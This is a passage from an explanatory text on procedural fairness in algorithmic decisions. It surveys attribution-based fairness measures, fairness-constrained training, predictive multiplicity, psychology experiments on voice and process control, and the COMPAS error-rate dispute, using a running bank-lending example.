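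Nine features can form 512 combinations, and the team trained a model on each. In the 2016 study, the most accurate model predicted correctly for 68.1% of defendants, but only 12% of workers accepted all of its features. A model that used only prior offences was about five percentage points less accurate, at 63.0%, and 95% of workers accepted it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then compared process fairness with the gaps in error rates between white and non-white people. In both data sets, the models with high process fairness had small gaps because the features people accepted carried little information about race. The team warned that this might not hold elsewhere. For example, most people would probably accept income as a feature in lending. But where one group earns much less than another, a model based on income could have high process fairness and still refuse the lower-earning group far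 more often.

Later work automated the choice of features. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) introduced an "unfairness weight" that sets how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy when a program selects features.

A score based only on inputs is perfect for a model that has no features and makes the same prediction for everyone, because there are no inputs to object to. The score also leaves out how a model uses its features. People who accept the use of missed payments in lending presumably expect them to count against an applicant, but a model that counted them in the applicant's favor would score just as well.

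### Comparing how a model treats similar people

Wang and colleagues object that a model can receive race as an input and give it almost no weight. They call a model procedurally fair between groups if similar people from different groups go through similar decision logic, and they use feature attributions to represent that logic. Their measure has four steps:

1. **Pair similar people.** Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar member of the other group for each. Then do the same in the other direction, which makes 100 pairs. Similarity here means a short distance between two people's features, after putting all the features on a common scale.
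2. **Compute the attributions.** A method called SHAP varies the inputs and records how the prediction responds. It produces a list of numbers for each person, one for each feature.
3. **Compare the two sets.** There are now 100 lists for each group. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the two collections differ as a whole.
4. **Run a permutation test.** Shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. The score is the p-value, which is the share of shuffles that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

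Suppose a man and a woman apply to the bank with the same income and one missed payment each. Income might add 0.20 to each applicant's credit score, and the missed payment might subtract 0.10. But his sex might add 0.08 while hers subtracts 0.08. If most pairs differ in this way, shuffling the group labels will rarely produce such a large difference. If it does so in 20 of 1,000 shuffles, the model's procedural fairness score is 0.02. Wang and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 or less as procedurally unfair. A score near 1 means that the two sets of attributions differ no more than they would after random relabelling.

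Wang and colleagues tested the measure on eight real data sets and a synthetic one. For each data set, they built one model from features only weakly correlated with the protected attribute and another that clearly favoured the advantaged group. The models built from weakly correlated features scored at least 0.943 on every data set except a small German one, where the score was 0.525. None of the models that favoured the advantaged group scored above 0.012.

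One of these models had a fair process by this measure but unequal outcomes. On a data set called Dutch, with records of 60,420 people, the model scored a perfect 1.000, but its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 14.0 percentage points. The team's limit for demographic parity was 10. None of the model's nine features correlated much with sex, but together they produced this gap.

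An unfair process also occurred alongside outcomes that passed the fairness test. On Adult, a data set for predicting people's incomes, an ordinary model scored 0.012 on process because it counted sex in men's favor and against women. Yet its equalized-odds gap was 0.089, within the same limit of 0.10. Hardt and colleagues had used constructed scenarios to show that a group metric can miss such treatment. Here, the metric missed it in a model trained on widely used data.

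The measure can also help to identify which features make a model's process unfair. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for one feature at a time. On the Adult data, they flagged sex and "relationship" in every run, the latter because its values include "husband" and "wife". Removing the flagged features and retraining the model reduced accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the nine data sets.

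### Training for fair process and training for equal outcomes

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made fair process part of the training itself. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. They added a penalty for treating similar people differently:

loss = prediction error + α × average difference between the attributions of paired people

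The penalty's weight, α, was 0.5. Training requires a penalty that changes smoothly as the model changes, so the p-value was unsuitable. SHAP was also too slow to run at every step. Training therefore used a faster attribution method, and the SHAP-based score was used only to evaluate the finished models.

The experiments used six real data sets and a synthetic one, with three of the real ones resampled to make the recorded outcomes less equal. In this table, each arrow goes from the figure for ordinary training to the figure for training with the penalty.

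| Data set | Process score | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| Bank (resampled) | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 | 86.2% → 83.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| Default (resampled) | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 | 79.7% → 79.5% |
| KDD (resampled) | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 | 94.0% → 92.8% |
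| LSAT | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Synthetic | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Mean | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

On average, the penalty raised the process score from 0.158 to 0.917, reduced the parity gap by about a third, and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, however, the gap widened from 0.239 to 0.261.

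Wang and colleagues explain the exception by tracing unequal outcomes both to differences already in the data and to how the model treats each group. The ordinary COMPAS model did not clearly favour either group, so the penalty had little to correct. The gap in outcomes came mostly from the data. For instance, if one group has more recorded prior offences, a model that treats every prior offence alike will still rate that group as riskier.

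They also tested the two sources separately. To isolate the model's effect, they removed information about the groups from the real data and then assigned each person to a made-up group at random, so the groups did not differ in any real way. Models trained to treat these groups differently produced parity gaps from 0.206 to 0.466. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained models with a fair process on the biased data. The gap was below 0.07 on five of the seven data sets, but 0.261 on COMPAS and 0.222 on the synthetic data.

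Wang and colleagues conclude that an unfair process influences outcomes more than biased data does. That is hard to establish from these experiments, because the result depends on how much unfairness they built into the models, and there is no common unit for comparing that unfairness with the bias in the data. The experiments do show that either one can produce a large gap in outcomes by itself.

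Training for equal outcomes, by contrast, did not make the process fairer. Wang and colleagues applied three established methods for achieving demographic parity. The parity gaps shrank considerably, but the process scores stayed near zero or, on COMPAS and LSAT, where the ordinary models had scored moderately well, fell. The attributions showed that the protected attribute now counted in favour of the disadvantaged group. The models had equalised outcomes roughly as the bank would by lowering its threshold for group B.

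In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues trained linear models and then set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the parity gap narrowed, because the model's bias offset the bias in the data. When they moved it further, the gap widened in the other direction. The process score fell steadily throughout.

The process score penalises this kind of compensation whatever the reason for it. Suppose an entrance test underestimates one group's ability by ten points. A college that adds ten points to that group's results would treat equally able applicants alike, but the measure pairs people by their raw results, so it would count this as treating similar people differently. A low score is therefore good evidence of different treatment, but someone still has to decide whether the treatment is justified.

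A 2026 study of prediction sets found another conflict between equal treatment and equal results. A prediction set is a list of possible answers from which a person makes the final choice, and its coverage is how often the list includes the right answer. Giving every group equal coverage worsened disparities in later decisions. One possible reason is that if a model is less certain about one group, that group needs longer lists to reach 90% coverage, and a doctor choosing among five diagnoses gets less help than one choosing between two.

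### Weaknesses of the attribution-based score

The score is reliable only if the attributions are. Wang and colleagues compared SHAP with two other attribution methods and found that the resulting scores were almost perfectly correlated. But this comparison used logistic regression models, which add up weighted features. Attribution methods can't differ much on such simple models, so the result is weak evidence about more complicated ones.

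Attributions can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2020 experiment in which Botty Dimanov and colleagues altered trained models so that the attributions for the protected attribute fell towards zero. The models' predictions stayed similar and their outcomes remained unequal. Wang and colleagues respond that a good measure has to compare all features, because others can stand in for the protected attribute. They then adapt Dimanov's technique to repair unfair models by reducing the attributions of every flagged feature. This makes it difficult to tell from the score alone whether someone has repaired a model or disguised its unfairness. The repaired models' outcomes also became more equal, which is somewhat reassuring.

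The measure also defines similarity as distance between recorded features, which assumes that those features are a fair basis for comparison. Fleisher's example of a bank that chose postcodes in order to discriminate shows the problem. The measure would pair Black and white applicants from the same postcode, and because their attributions would be nearly identical, the bank would get a high score.

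A fair model can score as unfair on this measure if the data contain no close matches. Wang and colleagues drew their pairs from a test set of 200 people, out of only 1,000 in the German data set. When they used all 1,000 people instead, the pairs became more similar and the same model's score rose from 0.525 to 0.708. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 records. For smaller data sets, they suggest generating artificial people as matches, which improved the results on the German data but adds assumptions.

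The number of pairs also affects the result, because a p-value reflects how easily chance could explain a difference, not how large the difference is. Wang and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 500 and found that the measure identified unfair models more reliably with more pairs. They chose 100 as a compromise between reliability and computing time. A bank that wanted to pass could use only ten pairs. With a very large number of pairs, even a trivial difference could bring the score below 0.05. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same number of pairs, and an auditor would also want to know how large the differences were.

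### How much of procedural justice these scores cover

In 2019, Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji objected that what machine-learning researchers call procedural fairness is narrower than procedural justice in law. Their objection also applies to the attribution-based measure, which appeared later. A bank could score 1.000 on that measure and still give applicants no notice, hear no objections and leave another person's missed payment in an applicant's file.

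A defender of the scores can concede this and argue that they measure something a fair procedure needs. A hearing does little for an applicant if the official then applies a rule that counts her sex against her. Notice and reasons may not reveal such a rule, since a bank could truthfully tell a woman that her income was too low without mentioning that it accepts lower incomes from men. An auditor who compares attributions for similar people might discover the rule when no single applicant could. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to existing methods.

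This is a good reason to use the scores, but not to call a model with a high score "procedurally fair" without qualification. The survey-based score is in one respect closer to the legal idea, since people who judge a feature can consider whether it is private or unreliable, but it still concerns what goes into the model. Neither score involves the person whose case is being decided.

### Side effects of removing an unfair influence

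Correcting one part of a model can change other parts that nobody objected to. Tang and colleagues call this a form of "disguised procedural unfairness" and illustrate it with a small linear model.

In the model, a protected attribute A affects the outcome Y directly. It also affects a variable M, which influences Y both directly and through another variable, L. Let A→Y stand for the strength of the direct link between A and Y, and write the other links in the same way. The objectionable effect of A is then

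(A→Y) + (A→M) × [(M→Y) + (M→L) × (L→Y)]

A further variable, C, also influences Y, and nobody objects to that influence.

There are several ways to make the whole expression zero. One published method sets A→Y and everything in the square brackets to zero. Another limits the total, which a programmer can achieve by setting A→Y and A→M to zero. Under either constraint, the program that fits the model adjusts the remaining links to predict as well as it can. Tang and colleagues found that the link between C and Y moved away from its true value, by an amount that depended on the method. A bank that removed the influence of sex in this way might give far more weight to time in the current job, and it could not justify that weight to an applicant who lost her loan because of it.

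Tang and colleagues propose fitting the model without any fairness constraint and then changing only what passes along the objectionable links. For each of those links, the program replaces people's actual values with a single reference value for everyone. The other links keep their original strengths and use people's real data, except where that data depends on a value the program has replaced. The program uses the reference values that give the least advantaged people the best predictions on average.

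An experiment on the Adult data treated the links from sex and marital status to income as objectionable. The best reference values treated everyone as a woman, rather than as a man, on the link from sex to income, and as married on the link from marital status to income. Among people with low recorded incomes, women's approval rate was already very low. An earlier method that changed women's recorded sex lowered it further, whereas the new method raised it.

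This approach protects the acceptable parts of a model better than constrained training does, but it requires an accurate causal diagram and agreement about which links are objectionable. It also mixes procedural and distributive justice, because any fixed reference value would treat everyone alike on an objectionable link, but Tang and colleagues choose among these values by looking at who benefits.

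### Equally good models that decide differently

Even a model that treats similar people alike may refuse someone because of chance in how it was trained. Training usually involves random steps, which are determined by a number called the seed. If a bank trains its classifier twice with different seeds, it may get two models that are equally accurate and equally fair by every group metric but disagree about particular applicants. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it leaves the bank without a good answer when an applicant asks why it used the model that refused her.

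Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* how large the disagreement can be. If each of m models misclassifies a share ε of the people in every group, and no two models misclassify the same person, the models can give conflicting decisions to a share mε of the population, up to 100%. The bank's classifier is wrong about 20% of applicants in both groups. Five models with that error rate could therefore disagree about every applicant, even though all five would be equally accurate for both groups.

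That result is a worst case, so Long and colleagues also measured what happens in practice. They trained ten models on records of American high-school students, changing only the random seed, and the models mostly agreed. They then applied a method for bringing each model closer to equalized odds, which reduced the gaps between groups and slightly lowered accuracy. Afterward, the models' predictions remained consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% the prediction became comparable to a coin flip.

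The result was similar for Brazilian college entrance exams. Fairness methods reduced the average equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made the models' scores much less consistent for half of the people. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of them, so equalized odds does not necessarily cause this problem.

An extra fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a classifier that uses one threshold. Without a fairness requirement, the single best threshold is zero, and its equalized-odds gap is 0.15. If the gap may not exceed 0.10, that threshold is no longer allowed, and two others tie for best, equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose score falls between them gets a favourable decision from one and an unfavourable decision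 from the other.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, examined which people get different decisions after a biased model is corrected. For example, a bank that approves too few women compared with men can narrow the gap by approving women it would have refused or by refusing men it would have approved. The two corrected models may have the same accuracy and fairness score, but they change decisions for different people, and one approves fewer applicants overall.

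Krco and colleagues applied several correction methods to five data sets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. In each data set, fewer than 9% of the people whose decisions changed under at least one method had them changed under every method. This is a strict measure of overlap, because it excludes anyone whose decision even one method left unchanged. Still, the result means that the choice of method largely determined who gained or lost.

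Running the same method again could also change the decisions for different people. On the Adult data, one method changed an average of 18.9% of decisions per run, but only 0.06% of people had their decisions changed in every one of the ten runs. Another method, which flips the decisions the original model is least confident about, involves no randomness, so it changed the same 11.2% of decisions every time. A bank would still need a reason for choosing that method over the others.

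Whether multiplicity makes a procedure unjust depends partly on how the bank uses its models. If it picks one model and applies it to everyone, it treats all applicants by the same rule. An applicant near the threshold in effect takes part in a lottery, which can be a fair way to choose between people with equal claims to a loan. But the bank has not told her about the lottery, and she may have a stronger claim than someone it approved. It would be worse if many lenders used the same model, because they would all reject the same people. Long and colleagues cite a warning by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that arbitrary decisions can become systematic in this way.

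Multiplicity can also let a bank choose a model for a reason instead of leaving the choice to a random seed. Among equally accurate models, the bank can look for one that is easier to explain or one that refuses fewer people from a disadvantaged group, as in the search for a less discriminatory alternative under disparate-impact law.

### Averaging many models

Long and colleagues propose reducing the disagreement with an ensemble, which averages the scores of many models trained with different seeds. One unusual model then has little effect on anyone's result. If two banks each average m separately trained models, giving every model equal weight, the probability that their scores for the same applicant differ by v or more is at most

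4 × e^(−v²m/2)

The limit shrinks quickly as m grows, but it starts high, so each bank would need 877 models to guarantee a 95% chance that the two scores differ by less than 0.1. In the experiments, only 30 models per ensemble on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data were enough to make the scores about as consistent as they had been before the fairness correction. The ensembles also kept their low equalized-odds gaps, although Long and colleagues could not prove that they always would.

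Training dozens of models takes little compute when the data is a table of loan applications, but a lot when each model is very large. An ensemble can also be harder to explain than one of its members. Consistent scores do not always lead to consistent decisions. If an applicant's average score is 0.501 and the threshold is 0.5, she could still be refused under another ensemble that scores her only 0.002 lower. The bank could send such close cases to a loan officer, who can ask for information that none of the models had.

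## Experiments with people on when a decision process seems fair

A loan officer who asks an applicant for more information gives her a say in the decision. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether having a say makes a decision seem fairer to people. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argued in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how people who go through the procedures perceive them.

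### Trials in the laboratory

The research began with a comparison of two kinds of trial. In an adversarial trial, each side's lawyer presents evidence for that side, and the judge mostly listens. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge leads the inquiry and does most of the questioning. The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments to find out which system gives the judge less biased information and which one people consider fairer. They published their work in a 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel went through the experiments one by one in a 1977 review.

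To study bias, Thibaut and Walker had people act as judges. Half of them first read a series of cases suggesting that the conduct in dispute was usually unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 for each side. Some heard all 50 from one presenter, as in an inquisitorial system, and others heard each side's facts from a separate presenter. The earlier cases made guilty verdicts more common, but they had less effect on people who heard two opposing presenters.

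Another experiment measured perceived fairness in a business simulation where participants were accused of espionage. Thibaut and Walker led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Participants and observers both preferred the adversarial trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when asked to choose between procedures, although French and German courts do not use the adversarial system.

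Thibaut and Walker also borrowed an idea from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. They asked some people to choose a procedure before learning which side of a dispute they would be on. These people also preferred the adversarial trial, so the preference did not depend on expecting the trial to favor their own side.

To explain the preference, Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, which is control over what evidence the decision-maker hears and how it is presented, from decision control, which is control over the verdict. The judge has decision control in both kinds of trial, but disputants have much more process control in an adversarial one. Ramona Bobocel and Leanne Gosse's handbook chapter *Procedural Justice* (2015) reports that people preferred to keep process control even when they had no control over the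 verdict, because it seemed fairer, and calls this one of the most significant findings. An applicant who can add a letter from her employer to her file has some process control, but she would have decision control only if she could overrule the bank.

Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted that they showed which legal system is better. In real European trials, opposing lawyers suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The inquisitorial trials in the laboratory sometimes left out so much of the lawyers' role that Diamond and Zeisel called them parodies. They also doubted that college students react as other adults do. These objections are good reasons not to rank national legal systems on this evidence. They matter less for the finding that people care about process control, which an exaggerated contrast can still show.

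Thibaut and Walker thought their results supported adversarial hearings in disputes over disability benefits. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled against George Eldridge in such a dispute.

### Leventhal's six rules

Courts settle disputes, but many decisions distribute something, such as pay rises or loans. In 1980, the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people might judge whether a procedure for distributing things is fair:

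- Consistency: it works the same way for everyone and over time.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker's self-interest and preconceptions do not affect it.
- Accuracy: it relies on as much good information as possible.
- Correctability: someone can change or reverse a wrong decision.
- Representativeness: it reflects the concerns of everyone it affects.
- Ethicality: it fits people's moral standards.

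The rules overlap with the legal requirements of an impartial decision-maker and a right of review, but a bank could break some of them even if its hearings were fair. For example, if a bank retrains its classifier every month with a new random seed, an applicant near the threshold might get a loan in March and be refused in April with the same file, which violates the rule of consistency over time.

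Leventhal's list was mostly speculation when he wrote it, but later research supported it. In 1986, Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair, and their answers included consistent standards and the ability to challenge a rating. They also mentioned two-way communication, which is not on the list. The support is uneven, however, because according to Bobocel and Gosse, the vast majority of experiments have varied only whether people can give their views, which most researchers treat as part of representativeness. Leventhal also expected people to weigh the rules differently in different settings, so a bank cannot tell from the list alone whether applicants would rather have a more accurate file or an easier appeal.

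### Being heard when it is too late

Researchers call the chance to give one's views "voice". Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted it because it helped them get a fair result. If that were the only reason, people would not value voice once a decision was final.

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) cite a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley as evidence that people judge outcomes fairer when they can express their opinions, even after a decision is final. Lee, Jain and colleagues argue that software should let people express concerns at every stage of a decision.

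People may therefore value being heard for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect, while still caring about the result. If a bank hears objections only after its refusal is final, applicants may get some of what they want from a hearing, but they have no chance of getting the loan.

### Process matters most to people who lose

In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples, including laboratory experiments and surveys of employees and people involved in lawsuits. A fair procedure usually made a larger difference to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. People reacted especially badly when the procedure was unfair and the outcome was also bad.

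Suppose approved applicants rate a bank 6.2 out of 7 after a fair process and 6.0 after an unfair one, while refused applicants rate it 4.5 and 2.5. The fair process then raises the rating by 0.2 points among approved applicants and 2.0 among refused ones. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects, 1.8 points, an interaction.

One experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. In 1993, Greenberg gave people clerical work and paid some of them less than their performance deserved. He also varied whether the measure of their performance was valid and how considerately the experimenter treated them. He then recorded how much money they stole. People stole the most when they were underpaid and the procedure was unfair.

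The few studies that found the opposite pattern tended to measure how people rated themselves, likely because a fair process makes it harder to blame someone else. If a bank refuses an applicant after a careful hearing, she may resent the bank less but think worse of herself.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not average the results, because the studies measured reactions as different as theft and commitment to an employer. Their review is good evidence that the pattern is common, but not of its size. If the pattern holds for loans, a bad process does more harm in the group with more refusals. The bank in the loan example refuses 62 people in group B and 44 in group A, so a process that treated every refused applicant equally badly would still affect more people in group B.

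People's opinions of the process and of the outcome also tend to affect different attitudes. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt describes a survey of factory employees about their latest pay rise. Their views of the procedure better predicted their commitment to the company and trust in their supervisor, while their views of the outcome better predicted satisfaction with their pay.

### A random pass or fail

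Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared how an algorithm's outcome and procedure affect perceived fairness. They recruited 590 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 579 responses. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. The algorithm did not exist. Each worker received a random pass or fail and learned of the deception only at the end.

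Before getting their result, the workers read one of several descriptions of the algorithm. Some saw similar error rates for all groups, such as 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women, while others saw unequal rates, such as 2.6% and 10.7%. The descriptions also differed in who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the company published details of it, and whether staff considered each case after the algorithm did. The workers had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing. They then rated fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

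| Change in the description or result | Effect on the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Failing instead of passing | −1.03 |
| Unequal instead of similar error rates | −0.40 |
| Published details instead of no public information | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Staff consider each case instead of the algorithm deciding alone | +0.09 (not significant) |

Failing lowered the rating about two and a half times as much as learning that the algorithm made far more errors for some groups. Together, all the differences in procedure explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The estimated effect of staff review has a margin of error of about 0.22 points, so review could have a small benefit, but not one as large as the effect of passing.

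Some procedures changed how strongly people reacted to bias. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by about half a point more when the company published details of the algorithm than when it did not. Publishing details thus made people more critical of a biased system. Unequal error rates also lowered the rating more when an outside firm had built the algorithm.

None of the procedures had a significantly larger effect on people who failed than on people who passed, so the results did not fit the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld had found. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the workers had only read about the procedures. They could not send in evidence or appeal, so the experiment did not test voice.

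### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

Lee and colleagues let people use a procedure instead of describing it to them. They brought 71 people to a laboratory in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece and took them home. Everyone gave points to the items they wanted, and a program called Spliddit assigned the items. Spliddit adds up the points each person gave to the items they receive and looks for the division that makes the product of these totals largest. For two people, totals of 60 and 60 (a product of 3,600) beat totals of 90 and 30 (a product of 2,700).

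Participants rated the fairness of the result three times. They gave the first rating right after seeing the division, and the second after reading the program's explanation of its method and seeing everyone's points. They gave the third after a chance to try out other divisions on the screen, discuss them and change the result as a group, which Lee and colleagues call outcome control. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. The rows for all 71 people combine the published averages for those whose first rating was 6 or 7 and those whose first rating was lower.

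| | First result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: all 71 people | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Own share: the 44 who first gave a 6 or 7 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share: the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Whole group's result: all 71 people | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation changed the average ratings little because it raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Some had felt sorry for a person who got an unpopular item, then saw that this person had wanted it. Others had been content with getting their first choice until they saw that someone else had received far fewer points. Part of the change would probably have happened without the explanation, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more typical one next time.

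Outcome control raised ratings much more clearly. All the groups considered the division fair afterwards, though only five of the 23 had changed it. Some participants tried other divisions and found none better. Many also valued the discussion. One had complained that the program's division did not feel fair because "I never got to tell them what I want", but the division began to feel fairer once people talked.

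This evidence for outcome control is weaker than it looks from the figures, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and no comparison group had a discussion without the power to change the result. The discussion alone might have produced much of the improvement, as we would expect from the research on voice.

The explanation also had side effects. Twelve people blamed a disappointing result on the participants who had entered the points, not on the algorithm. In one group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, but the group kept the original division after a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. Similarly, an applicant who learns from a bank's explanation that her missed payment lowered her score may blame herself and never ask whether one missed payment should count so heavily.

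### Why the results differ

Procedure made almost no difference in the Mechanical Turk experiment but a large difference in the laboratory, most likely because the workers read a sentence about a procedure, while the laboratory groups could see a table of everyone's points and change the result. The settings also differed. Workers who failed had lost, or thought they had lost, access to better-paid tasks, and they had nobody to talk to. The laboratory groups were dividing snacks with people in the same room, and some members tried to help whoever had done worst.

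The ratings also measured slightly different things. Wang, Harper and Zhu averaged answers to six questions, some about the process and some about its decisions. Lee and colleagues asked only whether the results were fair, so their figures show that outcome control made the division seem fairer, but not how people rated the procedure.

Studies of transparency have had different results, partly because researchers disclosed different information. Lee and colleagues discuss an experiment by René Kizilcec on software that adjusted the grades students gave one another. Explaining the method increased trust, but also showing students their original and adjusted grades reduced trust among those who had expected to do better. In another experiment, on insurance decisions, the style of explanation did not affect perceived fairness. Whether disclosure helps or hurts seems to depend on whether people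 approve of what they learn.

Having staff review an algorithm's decisions had no detectable effect on perceived fairness among Mechanical Turk participants, but other research has found that people consider hiring decisions fairer when a human manager makes them than when an algorithm does. These findings are compatible, because replacing an algorithm with a person is a bigger change than having someone check its work.

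### How fairness metrics might look to the people affected

People might also react differently depending on which fairness criterion a developer chooses. Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) considered this in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, a conceptual analysis rather than an experiment. They expected people to see outcomes as least fair under blinding, fairer under demographic parity or equal accuracy across groups, and fairest under equal opportunity or equalized odds. They then judged how well each criterion could signal that a procedure follows Leventhal's rules.

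| Leventhal's rule | Blinding | Demographic parity, equal accuracy | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | High | High | High |
| Accuracy | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ethicality | Low | High | High |
| Representativeness | Low | High | Moderate |
| Bias suppression | Low | Moderate | High |
| Correctability | Low | Low | Low |

Morse and colleagues therefore recommend demographic parity or equal accuracy when people worry that a group is under-represented, and equal opportunity or equalized odds when they worry about favouritism.

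Some of the ratings are doubtful. Consistency is rated high throughout because a program makes the decisions, but that is true whichever metric is used. If a bank achieves demographic parity by lowering its threshold for one group, its decisions might seem inconsistent to applicants in the other. The last row is more convincing, since no metric gives a refused applicant a way to correct her file.

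*Do the Ends Justify the Means?* leaves out voice because it treats voice as outside Leventhal's theory. This makes it easier to rate representativeness highly, since a bank could approve the same share of every group without letting anyone in those groups speak.

### Whose control counts

The nonprofit Kiva runs a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, and it has to decide which loans to show each lender. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* describes three workshops on this problem, held between December 2024 and June 2025 with nine Kiva employees from five departments. The workshops show what kind of control the employees thought a fair process should offer, but they did not test how any design affected people's views.

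The employees worried about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One called it "playing God" to tell lenders which loans were fair or had the most impact. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third feared that recommendations based on past loans would create an echo chamber. One proposal was to let lenders either search for themselves or have Kiva choose for them. The researchers suggest monitoring the process by tracking how many people search and how many rely on recommendations.

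Most of this control would go to lenders, but the ranking also affects whether borrowers get funded. A borrower has at least as strong a claim as a lender to know why her loan appears on the tenth page. No borrowers or lenders took part, partly for reasons of privacy and language, so the employees spoke for them. Ratings from lenders alone would not fix this, since lenders might approve of a process that gives borrowers no say.

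### Feeling fair and being fair

All these ratings measure opinions, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld state that they study perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it. The random results on Mechanical Turk show how much perceived fairness can differ from objective fairness. Workers who passed rated the procedures a full point fairer than workers who failed, but both groups had read descriptions of the same range of procedures, so the procedures could not explain the gap.

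Asking separately about process and outcome reduces this problem but does not remove it. Colquitt reports correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between people's ratings of the two, so each rating accounts for roughly 25% to 36% of the variation in the other. Some of this overlap may be accurate, since bad procedures do produce bad results, but some probably comes from people who dislike a result and then look for faults in the process.

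Voice is the easiest part of a procedure to fake. Suppose the bank adds a comment box to its refusal letters and deletes the comments unread. The experiment by Lind and colleagues suggests that applicants would think better of the bank, at least until they found out. Being heard plausibly has value when someone listens, even if it changes nothing, because it shows respect. But nobody at the bank reads these comments, so the applicants' satisfaction depends on a false belief.

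Ratings can also fall without the procedure becoming worse. Some of the people dividing snacks lowered their ratings because they had learned that someone else got much less, and the workers on Mechanical Turk judged bias more harshly when the company published details. A bank that chose its procedures by satisfaction alone would therefore have a reason to hide its error rates.

Counting how often hearings change decisions is not enough to tell real hearings from shams, because people may keep a decision they are free to change. Eighteen of the 23 groups did so with the division of snacks. A better test is to give the decision-maker a good reason to change the decision. For example, an auditor could put a stranger's missed payment in a test file, object to it as an applicant would, and see whether the bank corrects the file and decides again.

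## Records of automated decisions challenged in court or tested in use

A refused applicant can't plant errors in test files, and a bank has little reason to let anyone else do it. Most of what outsiders know about real systems comes from lawsuits, journalists who obtained records, and a few governments that published their own assessments. It helps to compare these cases by how the system distributed benefits and errors and by whether the people affected could check its decisions.

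### COMPAS and its errors by race

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was at first about distribution. In 2016, ProPublica journalists obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County through Florida's open-records laws. The county mainly used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the team matched the scores with criminal and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk".

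| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias largely on the two error rates. Northpointe, the tool's developer, relied on the last row, which is close to predictive parity. Because the base rates were unequal, a tool this inaccurate could not have equalised all three measures.

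The table counts only ratings. ProPublica's analysis did not cover how often judges followed the scores, so it doesn't show how many people stayed in jail because of a wrong rating.

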